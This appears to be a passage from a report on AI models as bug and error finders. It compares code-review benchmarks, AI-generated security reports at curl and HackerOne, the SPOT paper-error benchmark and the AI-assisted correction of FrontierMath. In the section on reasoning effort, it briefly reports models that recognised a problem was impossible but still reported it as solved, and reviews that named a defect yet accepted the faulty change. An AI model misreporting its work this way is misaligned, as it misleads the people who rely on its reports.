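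The models also tended to miss the same bugs. Another model had an 87% chance of finding a known bug if Luna found it in all nine of its runs, but a 5% chance if Luna never found it. A single run of Muse Spark 1.3 found 15.9% of the maintainers' bugs on average, and five runs combined found 26.7%.

### Reviewing a change before it goes in

Programmers usually review a proposed change, called a pull request, before adding it to a project. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off*, collected 1,000 pull requests from open-source projects, each with a bug that people later confirmed. Reviewers had caught half of the bugs before the change was added, and people found the other half afterwards. The models weren't told that a bug was present. They listed their findings, most severe first, and three other models voted on whether any finding matched the known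 bug.

The table gives averages over the two halves.

| Model | Bug caught by first finding | Bug caught by first five | Findings per review | Minutes per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36.2% | 47.7% | 2.3 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.8% | 58.3% | 2.8 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 42.3% | 71.9% | 6.3 | 10 |
| GPT-5.4 | 35.5% | 53.6% | 2.5 | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 36.4% | 55.6% | 2.4 | 5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 36.6% | 57.3% | 3.1 | 4 |

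The rise from 47.7% to 71.9% happened between February and July 2026. All the models used the same review tool and prompt, so the gain came from the models. But Opus 5 also took twice as long per review and wrote almost three times as many findings. If only the first finding is counted, the gain is 6 points instead of 24. OpenAI's models improved by less than 4 points on the first five findings and by about 1 point on the first alone.

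The test can't measure how often a model would criticise a sound change, because every change contained a bug. If no review reports the known bug twice, the table implies that roughly 21% of Opus 4.6's findings matched it, compared with 12% of Opus 5's. Many of the other findings may be real, as they were in PROBE, but a programmer would have to read more of Opus 5's findings for each known bug caught.

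Yang and colleagues also tested the same model under different conditions. Raising GPT-5.6 Luna's reasoning from the lowest setting to the highest increased its catch rate from 36% to 57%, at 23 times the cost. A prompt that encouraged a more thorough search added up to 5.8 percentage points at 10% more cost, while using several agents added 4.7 points at more than five times the cost.

The trend also held on 800 changes from two private company projects that the models could not have seen in training. Catch rates were up to 25.5 percentage points lower than on the public changes, partly because fewer of the bugs were visible in the changed lines. On the public changes, the researchers calculate that people and Opus 5 together would catch 82.1% of the bugs. But this figure depends on the test's design, which set the share of bugs caught by human reviewers at exactly half.

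### When a new model finds less

*OpenCodeReview* (2026) compared review tools on 1,505 known issues and found a different pattern for two of the same models. In Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, Opus 4.6 had a recall of at least 23% and a precision of 7–8%. With the newer Opus 4.8, recall was about 13% and precision about 16%. The newer model raised fewer unmatched issues but also found fewer known ones. In Yang's experiment, by contrast, it wrote more findings than its predecessor and caught more bugs. The instructions and tool used with a model can apparently affect whether an upgrade favors recall or precision, much as the length bonus shifted that balance for CriticGPT.

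Changing only the tool had an even larger effect. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, switching from Claude Code to OpenCodeReview cut the number of comments from 2,945 to 624. Precision rose from 8.3% to 30.6%, and recall fell from 16.1% to 12.7%. Users who saw only the precision might credit the model for a gain that came from the tool's better filtering.

Larger models don't always do better either. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026) tested five models on 150 samples and found that Claude Haiku 4.5 had higher recall and F1 than the larger Sonnet 4.6. It also reports an F1 of only 0.066 on real pull requests and warns that artificial tests greatly overstate performance. In *SWE-PRBench* (2026), no model found more than 31% of the issues that human reviewers had raised, and the scores of the top four models, including Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6, were statistically indistinguishable. In *From Static to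 Dynamic* (2026), Haiku 4.5 had the highest recall of seven models (63.0%), ahead of GPT-5.2 (56.1%), though GPT-5.2 had higher precision (62.2% against 57.9%).

Yet Haiku 4.5 came last of the ten models in Yang's experiment, catching 33.0% of the bugs within five findings. It ran without extended reasoning, which may explain part of the difference. The reference errors also differ. Yang's team kept only confirmed bugs and rejected reviewers' comments as the standard because many are trivial or a matter of taste. A model might predict reviewers' comments well and still miss serious bugs.

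More reasoning can help a model reject bad code. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need* (2026), three Claude 5.5 models reviewed changes to Django, a widely used web framework. They accepted fewer plausible but wrong changes at the high reasoning setting than at the low one, and most rejections seemed to name the actual defect. However, many of the reviews that accepted a wrong change also described its defect. Similarly, some models noticed that an engineering problem was impossible but still reported it as solved.

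Models also make the opposite error of rejecting correct code. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers* (2026) asked five models whether small functions met their written requirements. The models often rejected correct functions, and did so more often when the prompts were elaborate. Claude 4.5 often accepted no more than 6–7% of the faulty functions but rejected a moderate to high share of the correct ones. The test used short functions and did not involve running them, so these rates may not apply to whole projects.

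### Reports of security flaws

Reports of vulnerabilities, bugs that an attacker could exploit, get a stricter check because a project's maintainers decide whether each report is real. Some projects run a *bug bounty*, which pays outsiders for valid reports. According to *Refute-or-Promote* (2026), AI-generated submissions pushed the share of confirmed reports at curl, a widely used data transfer program, below 5%, and the project permanently closed its bounty. In March 2026 HackerOne, which runs bug bounties, paused its Internet Bug Bounty because AI had increased submissions beyond what people could check.

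These rates are weak evidence about the newest models. Anyone could submit a report, using any model and without checking it, so many careless submissions would lower the rate even if the best models were improving. The standard is also higher than in PROBE, because a real bug doesn't count unless it poses a security risk. But the rates do show that false alarms create work for maintainers, who have to read every report before they can dismiss it. Benchmarks such as GBQA don't measure this work.

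Adding more AI reviewers doesn't necessarily solve this. In one case from the same study, more than 80 agents unanimously agreed that the OpenSSL security software had a particular flaw, even though some of them had been told to look for reasons to reject the claim. A single practical test showed that the flaw did not exist.

### Errors in research papers

Reviewers of a research paper often can't run a test, and they may have to compare equations, tables and images across many pages. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) presents SPOT, a benchmark built from 83 recent papers with 91 errors. Each error was serious enough for a correction or retraction, and the papers' authors had acknowledged all of them. Models received the full text and images and were told to list every error and its location.

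OpenAI's o3 did best, with a recall of 21.1% and a precision of 6.1%. Gemini 2.5 Pro had 10.1% and 3.1%, and GPT-4.1 had 6.0% and 2.8%. At these rates, o3 raised roughly four issues per paper, and about one in 16 matched an acknowledged error. Most papers presumably contain no error this serious. If one paper in ten did, and o3 raised as many issues on the rest, fewer than one in 150 of its issues would match an acknowledged error.

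On SPOT, unlike on the code tests, recall and precision rise together from weaker to stronger models. Longer reasoning alone did not produce this gain in Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored about the same with extended reasoning (6.0% recall, 3.0% precision) as without it (5.8% recall, 3.2% precision). More attempts did help o3, raising its chance of finding a given error from 18.4% in one attempt to 37.8% in four.

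Detection rates varied widely by type of error. Within four attempts, o3 found 62.6% of the errors in equations and proofs but none of the duplicated images, while GPT-4.1 found 44.4% of the duplicated images. Son and colleagues counted every unmatched report as false. They thought it very unlikely that many were real errors, because experts in case studies found that models misunderstood calculations and conventions of the field. PROBE concluded the opposite about unmatched reports on code, so a precision of 6% can mean quite different things in the two settings.

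All ten models in SPOT's main comparison date from 2025 or earlier, so its scores are only a baseline for newer models. Even in 2025, results were mixed. *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs* (2025) describes the performance of leading reasoning models on full papers as impressive. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and Payan, 2025) is a larger test, with 713 pairs of papers and errors, but language models planted those errors, each meant to undermine one of the paper's main claims. Progress on it might not carry over fully to the mistakes that scientists make.

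### The correction of FrontierMath

One of the largest known cases of AI finding errors in expert work involves FrontierMath, a benchmark of several hundred very hard mathematics problems that specialists wrote and reviewed for the research organisation Epoch AI. In early second reviews of a random sample, Epoch AI found errors in about one problem in 20.

On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI announced in an update to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch believed most of the flags were valid and began a full human review. A month later it released the corrected version, described in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Epoch had corrected 135 problems and removed 12, a total of 42% of the original 350. Among the 50 hardest problems, it had corrected or removed 38%.

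AI therefore contributed to the correction, but Epoch hasn't said how many of the AI's flags its reviewers confirmed. The final total is higher than the share flagged in May, so either people or later AI checks must have found more errors, or the total includes faults that were not fatal. If the early sample had the same error rate as the whole set, the second reviewers caught only about one in eight faulty problems. Epoch also hasn't named the model used in the review, so the improvement could come from a stronger model, a better procedure or more time spent on each problem.

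Models had already exposed some faults just by solving problems. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* explains that, while testing GPT-5.2 Pro, Epoch found issues with two problems that this model and some others should have been credited with solving. A model that can solve research-level problems can reveal a wrong answer key by disagreeing with it, though an expert still has to work out which answer is right.
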